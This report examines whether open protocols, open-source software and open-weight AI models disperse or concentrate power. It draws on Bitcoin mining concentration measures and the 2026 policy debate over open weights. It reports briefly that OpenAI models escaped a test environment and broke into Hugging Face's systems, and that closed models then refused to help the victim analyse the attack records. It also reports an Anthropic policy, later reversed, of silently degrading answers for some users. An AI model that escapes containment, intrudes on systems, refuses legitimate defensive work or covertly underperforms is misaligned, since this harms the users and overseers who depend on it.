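# Does open technology disperse or concentrate power? Evidence from cryptocurrency mining, the internet and AI

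## Openness, power and the measurement of concentration

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a central bank or a company in charge. Its payments go into a shared public record, the blockchain, which grows by one batch of payments (a block) about every ten minutes. Adding blocks is called mining. It pays in new bitcoin, and anyone may do it without a licence or an application. Yet three organisations (Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool) added 64% of the 1,008 blocks mined over about a week to early October 2026, according to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*.

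Email is similar in that anyone may run a mail server, but most people use a few large providers. Anyone can also download a capable AI model, though few people own the chips to run one for millions of users. Does open access spread economic and political power, or does it mostly move power to whoever owns the next thing people need? Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and part comes from loose use of the words "open", "power" and "concentrated", which is easier to clear up.

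### What "open" can mean

An open technology is a protocol, program or model that anyone may use, copy and build on without the owner's permission.

An open protocol is a published set of rules that computers use to exchange messages. Email and Bitcoin both run on open protocols. Any programmer can write software that follows the rules and connect it to everyone else's without anyone's permission. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Nottingham attributes the Internet's early spread partly to this freedom.

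Developers of an open-source program publish its code under a licence that lets others read, change and share it. The standard definition, given in the nonprofit Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), does not allow a licence to exclude any person or field of use, including business.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets others download its weights, the numbers that training produces. The developer usually keeps the training data private. Releasing only the weights does not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard for open-source AI, which also requires the training code and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that Meta released LLaMA-2's weights and architecture, but that neither the Initiative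 nor the European Union recognises the model as open source. Someone who has only the weights can run a model and train it further, but cannot reconstruct how the developer made it.

These technologies all give people permission to use them, but changing them takes more than a legal right. A programmer can alter the Bitcoin software in an afternoon, but the altered copy is of little use unless other people accept the blocks it produces. Forking an open system means copying it and continuing it under different rules or different control. Nottingham observes that the resources needed to maintain a fork can leave users of even an open-source project dependent on the people who run it.

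Permission to use a system is different from a say in how it is run. The Open Source Definition doesn't give users a vote on the next release, and the developer of an open-weight model alone decides what goes into the next model and whether to publish it. Optimists about open technology often infer that people who are permitted to use it will gain a say in how it is run, without showing how one leads to the other.

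### Economic and political power

In this report, economic power is the ability to set prices, keep rivals out and take profits that competition would otherwise reduce. Political power is the ability to make the rules other people must follow, censor what they do, or coerce them. Nottingham's definition of centralization covers both. It describes a condition in which one entity or a small group has the exclusive ability to "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" some function.

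It helps to distinguish between kinds of power because one can exist without much of another. A mining pool may charge a low fee because its customers can switch to other pools, yet still choose which payments enter a quarter of all blocks. A maker of mining chips may earn high margins but have no influence over any payment. A government that owns no mining machines may order a pool on its territory to refuse certain customers.

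The same split appears in AI. Smith and colleagues describe a power to encode values. Whoever trains a model decides, through the data and later tuning, what it will and won't discuss. They give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, where users found that the model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. The model's weights are free to download, but every copy retains DeepSeek's choices, at least until someone with the skill and the chips retrains it.

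Power can also be held at different layers of a system. Bitcoin's protocol is open, but its chips, electricity, machines, mining pools, software and coin exchanges can each have many owners or few. Nottingham argues that efforts to decentralize one layer often just shift control to another, such as the governance of the design. The web is the best-known case. Its protocols stayed open while large sites used network effects (a site gains value for each user as others join) to dominate social networking and online marketplaces. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, is a milder case. Its switch away from mining in 2022 took close coordination by a community that supposedly had no centre. Nottingham concludes that open standards may be necessary for dispersed control but are not sufficient. The argument rests on a few well-chosen cases, so it shows that control can shift between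 layers but not how often it does.

### How Bitcoin mining works

To pay in bitcoin, a person signs a transaction and sends it to the network. Computers called nodes, each with its own copy of the record, check the transaction and pass it on. A miner gathers waiting transactions into a candidate block and adds a hash, or fingerprint, of the previous block. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Survey of Distributed Consensus Protocols for Blockchain Networks* that this chaining makes the record hard to falsify, because anyone who edits an old payment breaks the match with every later hash.

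The miner must then solve a puzzle. A hash function turns the candidate block into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation, and the block is valid only if that number is below a set target. If it isn't, the miner changes a filler value in the block and tries again. No known method is faster than guessing, but checking an answer takes only one calculation. In early October 2026, the whole network made about 960 billion billion guesses per second, a hashrate of 960 exahashes per second.

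Mining is deliberately wasteful because anyone can create unlimited identities on an open network. If each participant had one vote on the next block, one person could register a million participants and win every time. Proof of work instead gives the right to add a block to whoever first solves a computational puzzle. This ties influence to a cost that nobody can fake, but it also gives the most influence to those who can meet that cost most cheaply.

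The winner sends out the block, the nodes check it, and the winner collects 3.125 new bitcoin plus the fees that payers attached. In the October week, fees made up less than 1% of the total for most pools. The number of new bitcoin per block halves roughly every four years.

The software resets the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, so that blocks keep arriving at ten-minute intervals on average. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reported that difficulty fell 19.9% from its November 2025 peak as miners switched off machines and moved electricity to AI data centres. Because of this adjustment, the network issues about 450 new bitcoin a day however many machines are running, so a miner with hashrate *h* on a network with total hashrate *H* can expect *h*/*H* of the day's rewards. If every miner doubles its equipment, their power bills rise but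 their shares stay the same.

A small miner working alone depends heavily on luck. At the October hashrate, a machine that makes 200 trillion guesses per second has about one chance in 4.8 million of finding any given block, or one block every 91 years on average. Miners therefore join pools, which combine their work and share the rewards. The pool sends each machine a block template, the list of transactions to work on. The machine sends back guesses that miss the real target but meet an easier one, and the pool pays the miner according to how many it receives.

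A pool that mines 27% of the blocks need not own 27% of the machines, or any of them. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* points out that, under the protocol in general use, the pool operator chooses which transactions go into the block template even when the machines have many owners.

### Training and running an AI model

An AI language model starts as a set of random weights. Software feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment (a token) with the real one, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, on people's judgments of its answers, and on tasks where a computer can check the result.

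All of this takes compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them. The first and longest stage takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, according to a common rule of thumb. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about 475 years, so a developer would need nearly 6,000 of them to finish within a month.

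Running the model once takes far less computation than training it, roughly two operations per weight for each token it produces. But this computation is repeated for every question from every user, and the amount grows quickly when a model works for hours on one task. At two bytes per weight, the invented model also takes up 200 gigabytes of memory, several times what the graphics card in a good home computer can hold.

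An ordinary open-source program, such as a text editor, costs almost nothing to run once downloaded. Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for the computing power to run it. Smith and colleagues point out that limited access to compute narrows who can take part even when the code and models are open.

### Two measures of concentration

Economists and competition authorities mostly measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares in a market. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000.

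*Quantifying Decentralization* (Srinivasan and Lee, 2017) introduced the Nakamoto coefficient, a cryptocurrency measure named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. It is the smallest number of participants who together hold more than half (51% in the paper) of the resource that gives control of the system. A low number means high concentration, the reverse of the HHI.

Here is an invented market with eight firms:

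| Firm | Share (%) | Share squared | Running total of shares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 900 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 400 | 50 |
| C | 15 | 225 | 65 |
| D | 10 | 100 | 75 |
| E | 10 | 100 | 85 |
| F | 5 | 25 | 90 |
| G | 5 | 25 | 95 |
| H | 5 | 25 | 100 |

The squared shares add up to an HHI of 1,800. A and B together hold exactly half, which is not a majority, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 3.

Now suppose the observer learns that B and C have the same owner. The market has not changed, but the joint share is 35%, so the HHI rises to 2,400 and the coefficient drops to 2. Combining shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the HHI, here 2 × 20 × 15 = 600.

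Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A merger that raises the HHI past that level and by more than 100 points faces a legal presumption against it, which the firms may rebut. The cut-offs are conventions. US authorities raised them in 2010 and returned to the older, lower ones in 2023. Some trackers still use the 2010 cut-offs. *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a page by the mining equipment seller D-Central, gave an HHI of 1,491 for June 2026 and labelled it "unconcentrated", although under the current guidelines anything between 1,000 and 1,800 is moderately concentrated.

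The two measures can also change by very different amounts. If firm A in the table takes one percentage point from firm D, the HHI rises only from 1,800 to 1,842, but the coefficient falls from 3 to 2 because A and B now hold 51% between them. A drop like that does not mean competition has collapsed.

The measurement also depends on which layers are included. Srinivasan and Lee divided Bitcoin into six layers: mining, node software, developers, exchanges, nodes by country, and ownership of coins. They used the lowest coefficient among them as the score for the whole system, reasoning that an attacker needs to capture only one essential part. Bitcoin scored 1 because most nodes ran the same program, Bitcoin Core. The score improves if software is left out, but it is 1 again if countries with substantial mining capacity are counted as a layer, because China had more than half of the mining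 at the time. Srinivasan and Lee acknowledge that people will dispute which layers are essential. That is an important concession, because the choice of layers can determine the score.

In the reply *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, Harding, who writes about Bitcoin's technology, goes further and questions whether a score of 1 for software is bad at all. Two programs meant to apply the same rules may differ because of a bug, and the difference could split the users whose agreement keeps the rules in place. On this view, a single shared program protects users against anyone who wants to change the rules, provided enough people review its code.

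### Reading a share

Both measures assume that the list of owners is accurate, and often it isn't. Miners' shares come from labels that pools choose to write into their blocks. Harding thinks the ideal would be many small anonymous miners and no labels, in which case better decentralization would make the statistics worse. Labels can also hide a common controller, as with firms B and C. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) reports that several smaller pools send out templates so similar to AntPool's that observers assume they are passing on AntPool's work under their own names.

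Chance also affects how many blocks a pool finds. A pool with a quarter of the hashrate should find 252 of 1,008 blocks in a week, but anything from about 225 to 279 would be unremarkable, so small weekly changes in the rankings are weak evidence that pools' shares of the hashrate have changed.

Market share also doesn't measure how hard it is for customers to switch suppliers. Two markets can both have an HHI of 2,400 even if customers in one can switch by editing a line in a settings file, while customers in the other would have to rebuild their business. The leading firm in the first market may have hardly any power over price. Nottingham treats the ability to switch as a core check on centralization. For many questions about power, it seems more informative than market share, though it is much harder to quantify.

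The power a large share gives its holder depends on the system. In Bitcoin, a group with more than half of the hashrate can in theory outpace all other miners and reverse past payments. But by b10c's figures, even a pool with 40% has about a 50% chance of out-competing all the others over six blocks, a common waiting time before people treat a large payment as final. Harding considers payments that old quite safe only if no miner has more than 10%. The security company Trail of Bits accordingly defines the Nakamoto coefficient more loosely, as the minimum number of entities needed to disrupt a system, which can be fewer than the number needed for a majority.

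A majority of miners can reverse or refuse payments, but they cannot award themselves extra coins, because the nodes of the people who receive bitcoin would reject the blocks. By contrast, a company that handles 51% of the world's AI use gains no technical ability that it lacked at 49%. Its power depends on what its customers could use instead.

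## The case that openness disperses power

If a supplier's power depends on what its customers could use instead, then a technology that keeps alternatives available should weaken that power. Most people who expect openness to disperse power reason this way, though few of them spell it out. Pieced together from several advocates, the argument has four steps:

1. **Entry.** Nobody can refuse a newcomer, because the rules, code or weights are public.
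2. **Exit.** Users who dislike a supplier can move to another, or fork the system and take a working copy with them.
3. **Discipline.** Suppliers know this, so they keep prices near cost and avoid arbitrary rules, even when hardly anyone leaves.
4. **Spread.** The technology reaches people whom an owner would have turned away or priced out, and some of them become suppliers or inventors themselves.

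If all these steps hold, even a very large market share gives its holder little power. The steps depend on one another, though. The rights to enter and leave do little for users unless they have an alternative and the means to switch to it.

### What a threat of entry can do

Economists have studied the discipline step most closely. Baumol's *Contestable Markets* (1982) defines a contestable market as one with free entry and costless exit. Entry is "free" if a newcomer, though it may have to spend money, can use the same techniques as the established firm and customers consider its product just as good. Exit is costless if the newcomer recovers its outlay when it leaves.

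In such a market, if an established firm charges more than its costs, a rival can enter, undercut it, take the profit and leave before the firm can respond. The firm can prevent this only by giving up the excess profit in advance, so even a monopolist earns no more than a normal return. Where two or more firms sell the same product, its price must equal the cost of making one more unit.

The result depends on the entrant being able to recover what it spends to enter if it later leaves. Suppose instead that it must spend *S* dollars it can't recover by leaving, and expects to serve *q* customers for *T* months before the established firm cuts its price. If *m* is the monthly margin per customer, entry pays only when *m* × *q* × *T* is greater than *S*. The established firm can therefore charge up to *S*/(*qT*) above cost without attracting an entrant.

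A hypothetical AI service has a million customers and needs six months to react to a new rival. If the rival must spend $1.2 billion training its own model, the service can keep a margin of up to $200 per customer per month without attracting the rival. If the rival can download an equally good model and spend only $1.2 million setting it up on rented chips, that margin falls to 20 cents. This is probably the best economic argument for open weights, but it works only while the downloadable model is about as good as the paid one, and somebody still has to pay to train the next one.

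Baumol offered the theory of contestable markets as a benchmark and warned that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. The theory also deals with prices and waste, not with whether a supplier refuses certain payments or follows a government's orders. A dominant supplier that does either loses business only if enough customers care.

### Leaving, complaining and copying

Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two ways people can respond to an organisation in decline: leaving (exit) or staying and pressing for change (voice). He doubted that exit alone was always enough, partly because the customers who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

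Forking combines the two responses. Users who object to a decision can leave with the code and run it their own way, and that possibility gives their complaints more weight before they leave. Someone who quits a closed service usually starts again from nothing, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps the file, which makes exit credible. The developer can't recall the model, raise its price or change how it behaves, even if it proves dangerous. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives this lack of control as a reason to worry about very capable open-weight models.

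The best-known theory behind the spread step comes from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). Benkler described "commons-based peer production", in which many people build a shared resource, such as Wikipedia or the Linux operating system, without a boss assigning tasks or a price limiting who can use the result. This became practical partly because so many people already owned the main equipment, a computer with an internet connection.

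AI training doesn't fit that condition well. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-source software runs on contributed labour, which requires little beyond people's time, while training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and energy. Volunteers can adapt and test a released model much as they improve a program, but it is less clear who would pay for a new one.

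### What Nakamoto wanted from Bitcoin

Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, wanted to remove the trusted middleman. In *Bitcoin open source implementation of P2P currency*, Nakamoto complained that people had to trust central banks not to debase money and commercial banks not to lend it out recklessly. A company at the centre of a payment system can also override its users. Encryption had already let computer users protect their files without trusting a system administrator, and Nakamoto wanted money to work the same way.

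Bitcoin also had a modest political aim. When a correspondent objected that cryptography would not solve political problems, Nakamoto (2008), in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, agreed, but hoped to "gain a new territory of freedom for several years". Governments had been good at shutting down centralised networks such as the music-sharing service Napster, but decentralised ones such as Gnutella and Tor seemed to be surviving.

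The design Nakamoto introduced in the 2008 paper *Bitcoin* relies on computers being free to join and leave without identifying themselves. The paper describes proof of work as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote". When ordinary processors could do the work, that may have sounded close to one person, one vote, but a person with a thousand processors would have a thousand votes.

Nor does the paper require every miner to be small. It requires honest participants together to have more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. If the honest share is *p* and the attackers' smaller share is *q*, the chance that the attackers ever catch up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)^*z*. Nakamoto then allowed for blocks that attackers might prepare in secret, and worked out how long the recipient of a payment should wait to keep the risk of reversal below 0.1%:

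| Attackers' share of computing power | Blocks to wait | Time at ten minutes per block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | about 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | about 2.4 days |

A large hostile miner with less than half of the network's computing power makes payments slower to settle but doesn't break the system. If it has half or more, no wait is long enough to make a payment secure. Nakamoto argued that a miner with a majority should still earn more by collecting new coins honestly than by undermining the currency that makes up its own wealth. This argument relies on the miner's self-interest, not on miners being free to enter or leave.

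Nakamoto (2010) also expected few people to run the network's computers once it grew. The remaining nodes would be "big server farms", and everyone else would just make payments. So Nakamoto expected openness to stop any single institution from controlling money, but accepted considerable concentration among the operators.

### The letter of July 2026

The argument reached AI policy in the summer of 2026. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it.

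The first version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia's, had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's version (2026) has the same text and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined by then, but Anthropic had not.

The signatories make every step of the argument. They say that start-ups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one (entry), and that customers who hold the weights can run them anywhere, so they don't depend on a single provider (exit). They argue that the resulting competition lowers costs and spreads the gains (discipline), and that AI reaches factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms (spread). They add that a few closed models would be single points of failure and would leave critical technology with a few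 providers.

The letter supports this with an analogy to open-source software rather than with market data. Part of the argument is easy to accept, because if twenty companies can host the same weights, a customer can compare their prices. The letter's claim that competition in chips will also increase is harder to accept. A popular open model gives people a reason to buy chips, but does not by itself create another company that can make them.

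An incident that same month gives some support to the spread step. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, closed commercial models refused on security grounds, Axios reported, so it used open models that it could run itself. The closed providers' rule was meant to stop attackers, but here it blocked a victim of an attack. This single case doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Amodei disputed the letter on that point while opposing a ban, according to Forlini.

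Many signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models. Artzi adds that Nvidia is better off with many customers, none strong enough to develop its own chips, so dispersion among AI developers could strengthen their supplier. Replit, a coding platform that buys models from others, benefits when they are cheaper, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Academics have an interest too. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own.

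OpenAI is the more surprising signatory, because it earns its money from closed models and cheap open ones threaten its margins. Forlini suggests it feared that the government would decide which models companies may offer. The administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. Signing also required little of OpenAI, because the letter calls on policymakers to act and doesn't commit any company to releasing weights.

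The argument may still be right. Replit hopes for lower prices, as the discipline step predicts a customer would. But the number of signatories is weak evidence that open weights disperse power, because many of the companies would have reason to sign even if open weights didn't.

### Entry to the frontier

In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski bases his argument mostly on who can enter the field. Konwinski co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, which both signed the letter. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where the best scientists can do leading work only by joining one of a few secretive companies.

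His main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade some answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers protested and Anthropic reversed course. Konwinski objected less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it had the right to make it. In Hirschman's terms, though, the researchers won through voice, even against a closed supplier. Openness would also have given them the option of exit.

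Konwinski also cites the history of the internet. He argues that telecom and computing companies had every incentive to build a closed network, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept the foundations open, and whole industries grew on top of them. This is good evidence that open foundations encourage invention, but mixed evidence that they disperse power, because some of those industries produced the dominant sites that Nottingham describes.

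Konwinski doesn't think permission is enough. He wants a "research commons" with its own large-scale compute, access to leading models, and public and philanthropic money. He concedes that even this would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories.

### A balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a more political argument in the company's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He says safety comes from many people and institutions with strong AI keeping one another in check. He rejects the idea that a small group should control "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human capacity, for everyone's benefit. He reasons that people have conflicting values, so no single system could be benevolent to all of them.

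He illustrates this with a lawsuit. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes a similar argument about hackers and businesses.

The example assumes that everyone's lawyer is about equally good. Yet elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg argues that criminals with AI won't overwhelm the police because defenders will have "more compute to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". If so, the richer side in a lawsuit can also buy more intelligence from the same model. Meta itself plans to offer free versions and auction extra compute to those who want to pay.

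Much of the essay is also about access to services that Meta would run, rather than openness. A free assistant on Meta's computers may reach billions of people, but they can't copy it, and Meta can change it. The essay gives less space to open models, though Zuckerberg calls open source an important force against centralisation and promises to resume releasing "some" models. In July 2025 he had stressed caution about what to release, Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (2025). By August 2026 Meta was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and had promised a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta had by then struggled to keep up with closed rivals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and a company that is behind has less to lose by giving models away.

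Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) made an earlier, academic version of the balance-of-power argument in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*. They argued that if developers built AI that could perform most intellectual tasks and reliably did what its makers intended, a company or government that kept it closed would gain unprecedented power. If the system were open, regulators could use it to watch companies, and consumers could use it to protect themselves.

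Eiras and colleagues claimed only that openness made a balance "more likely", and they listed inequality among the risks of both open and closed AI. They also expected capital, infrastructure, expertise and data to favour the largest companies, which could lead to "neo-feudalism". They considered openness one of the most important countermeasures, but did not claim that it removed those advantages.

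### A weak claim and a strong one

The case that openness disperses power includes a weak claim, that openness leaves power less concentrated than closure would, and a strong claim, that openness is enough to prevent concentration.

Konwinski holds the weak claim, as do Eiras and colleagues and, on a fair reading, the letter's signatories. The signatories sometimes promise broadly shared gains without conditions, but they also ask the government to widen access to compute and pay for shared datasets and tools, which would be unnecessary if open weights were enough. Zuckerberg's courtroom example comes close to the strong claim, but his essay as a whole does not, because he worries that a self-improving AI could outweigh everyone else combined and wants several companies to build enormous amounts of compute to prevent this. Nakamoto called Bitcoin "completely decentralized" in 2009, but made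 its security depend on an honest majority, which the open design can't guarantee.

So hardly anyone here defends the strong claim in full. It is still worth testing, because the weak claim can be true even when power is highly concentrated. For example, an open market with three dominant firms would satisfy the weak claim if the closed alternative were a monopoly.

The two claims lead to different predictions:

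| Situation | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases a good open substitute | Prices fall and more suppliers appear | Prices also stay near cost afterwards |
| A leading supplier raises its fee or refuses some customers | More customers leave than in a similar closed system | Enough leave, or threaten to, that the supplier backs down |
| An essential input becomes scarce | Concentration may grow, but stays below that of a closed system | The input's owners gain no lasting power |
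| Ten or twenty years pass | Large firms may dominate, though less than under closure | No firm keeps lasting power over prices or rules |

A high market share alone does not refute the strong claim, since Baumol's monopolist has no power over the price despite holding the whole market. What happens after a supplier misbehaves is better evidence. The claim would fail as a general rule if, in even one well-documented open system, a few firms kept excess profits or imposed unwelcome rules for years while entry remained legally free.

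The weak claim is harder to refute because testing it requires a comparison with a closed system, and Bitcoin has no closed equivalent. AI offers a better comparison, since open-weight and closed models compete for the same customers. But the prices of closed models already reflect competition from open ones, so comparing the two would tend to understate the effect of openness.

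## The case that openness moves power to the owners of scarce inputs

People who doubt that openness disperses power usually accept that it makes the open part of a system cheap, but they expect profit and control to pass to whoever owns the parts that are still scarce. If an AI model becomes free, for example, a service that uses it still needs chips, electricity and customers.

### The economics of complements

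Two products are complements if people use them together, such as printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people want more of the other, so its seller can sell more or charge more. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote that smart companies therefore try to commoditise their products' complements, which means making them so interchangeable that sellers can charge little more than cost.

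Spolsky's main example was the personal computer. IBM built its PC from off-the-shelf parts and published how they fitted together, so that other firms would make cheap add-ons. Microsoft licensed an operating system to IBM but kept the right to sell it to others. Other firms then made compatible PCs, competition drove prices down, and nearly every machine needed Microsoft's system. The open design spread power among computer makers and helped Microsoft gain a near-monopoly in operating systems.

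In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), the business scholars Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor made a more general claim, the "law of conservation of attractive profits". They argued that when one stage of production becomes a commodity, the chance to earn high profits usually reappears at a neighbouring stage, where products still aren't good enough and customers will pay for better ones. In PCs, the assemblers' margins shrank while Microsoft and the chipmaker Intel prospered.

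"Law" is too strong a word, because competition can also reduce total profit by lowering prices for customers. Whether profit moves to the neighbouring stage or goes to customers depends largely on how easily producers can expand that stage.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI service at 10 cents per answer. Compute costs 4 cents, including a normal return for the owner of the chips, and the company keeps the other 6 cents because nobody else has its model. At a price of *p* cents, customers buy 160 − 10*p* million answers a day, so they buy 60 million at 10 cents, which is the company's most profitable price.

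Now someone releases an equally good model. Anyone with chips can offer the service, so nobody can charge extra for the model. The new price depends on how many answers the existing chips can produce:

| Daily capacity (million answers) | New price (cents) | Chip owners' extra profit per answer (cents) | Users' saving per answer (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 90 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
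| 60 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

If chips are plentiful, users gain the whole 6 cents and buy twice as many answers. If the chips were already running at full capacity, users gain nothing from the release because there are no more answers to sell. They still bid 10 cents for each answer, and the chip owners collect the 6 cents that used to go to the model's owner.

Capacity may not stay plentiful. If cheap answers attract new uses and demand doubles at every price, a capacity of 120 million is no longer enough, and the price rises back to 10 cents. But a model that needs half as much computing per answer doubles capacity without any new chips.

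When people can build more, high prices also lead them to add supply, which brings prices back down. If a new data centre takes two years to build, the chip owners' windfall may last about that long. It could last much longer if few firms can make the chips, if the grid can't supply the power, or if a handful of owners choose to build slowly.

AI prices offer weak hints of the middle case. *Open models close the gap as value leaves the weights* (Linford, August 2026) described open models pushing prices towards zero while Nvidia reportedly raised some server prices by more than 15%. We would expect this if the argument is right, but more expensive components could also explain the increase. The same newsletter mentions an anonymous model, Ox Alpha, whose operator said it would give away 100 trillion tokens a day. The operator apparently had spare compute or was willing to lose a lot of money.

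### The exchange of August 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the scarce-input argument in a public dispute that began with a rumour. On the *All-In* podcast of 14 August, the investor Gavin Baker said several people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker added that he probably wouldn't bet on it. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas also denied it and said concentrated economic power was one of the company's main worries.

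Baker replied to Douglas that if AI is dangerous, the response can be either regulation that concentrates it in a few chosen companies and politicians, or wide distribution (*达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, Chinese translation by 瓦砾村夫, 2026). He saw reasonable arguments on both sides but preferred distribution. He wanted as many AI systems as possible, to raise the odds that one of them would share his values. He also thought Amodei had already lost the argument, because nearly every large company except Anthropic had signed the July letter on open weights.

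Amodei replied on X on 15 August that this was a false choice. He made one claim about technology and another about institutions, which need to be considered separately.

Amodei argues that AI technology tends to concentrate power whatever regulators do. Open weights help a little, he wrote, but "simply shift the concentration somewhat" to those with the most compute and chips, whom he described as "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models.

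He attributed the tendency to scaling laws, the measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and the model's quality. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), an early study, estimated that ten times the compute cut a model's prediction error by about 11%. Each further reduction of that size costs ten times as much as the one before, and soon only a few organisations can pay for it.

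But the same figures mean that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is only one step behind. Whether that concentrates power depends on how much users value the extra step. A company that wants to sort invoices may not care about it, while a government looking for flaws in a rival's software may pay almost anything for the better model. We can't tell from scaling laws alone which kind of demand will dominate.

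Amodei argued that fair institutions disperse power better than open weights do. In what he called a crude analogy, he compared them to the court system, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people far better than mob justice. He wanted rules that constrain the leading labs, deal with AI's dangers and leave room for open-weight models. He cited SB 53, a Californian AI safety law that Anthropic had supported, as evidence of good faith, and said that it exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also favoured stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones, and a body like FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates its own members.

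These exemptions would help small challengers, but perhaps only while they stay small. Amodei also supports testing open-weight models once they get close to the frontier, which is when they begin to threaten the leaders. There may be good safety reasons for that, but it weakens the claim that such rules favour challengers.

If power comes from owning compute, as Amodei argues, testing models would not disperse it, because testing does not change who owns the compute. His rules would restrain the owners without increasing their number, though that restraint may still be worth having.

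### The replies

Baker's first reply, about 20 minutes later, was friendly. He praised Amodei for debating in public and advised him to talk less about risk, but did not address the point about compute.

David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and former White House AI adviser, was less friendly and posted nine replies, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. He noted that Amodei had not denied the "only private company" remark. He also invoked the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which holds that an industry tends to gain control of its regulation and use it for its own benefit, because the gains go to a few organised firms while the costs are spread across the public. Sacks wrote that a federal agency that reviewed models before release would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He expected long queues and an advantage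 for China, and called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

Stigler's theory is a good reason to scrutinize any rule that a leading company proposes. But it fits this case imperfectly, because the industry was divided. Anthropic would have had to prevail over Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta to capture a regulator for itself. A more likely danger is a set of rules that all the giants can afford to follow but a start-up can't.

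Kahn objects that regulation and competition often coexist, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all under food safety rules. The example shows that regulation need not destroy competition, but opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars, so the example is weak evidence about markets where entry is already very expensive.

In *taxi driver*, the newsletter mtslive calls the choice between distributing and centralising too black and white. The United States treats firearms as too dangerous to fully distribute or fully centralise, and most of its gun policy lies between the two. The newsletter adds that if the state makes no rules, AI companies will make many of the same decisions themselves.

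Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, defended open models on different grounds. He argued that AI amplifies human intelligence by widening access to knowledge, as the printing press and the internet did, and that societies need AI systems with different values for the same reason they need diverse media. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he had earlier told an audience that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist the printing press.

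The press is a useful comparison partly because printing also needed costly equipment. Craftsmen could build more presses, and by 1500 printers were at work in more than 200 European towns. LeCun's analogy holds if compute spreads like that. If compute stays with a few owners, they will control the equipment needed to run AI models, even if many of the models are free.

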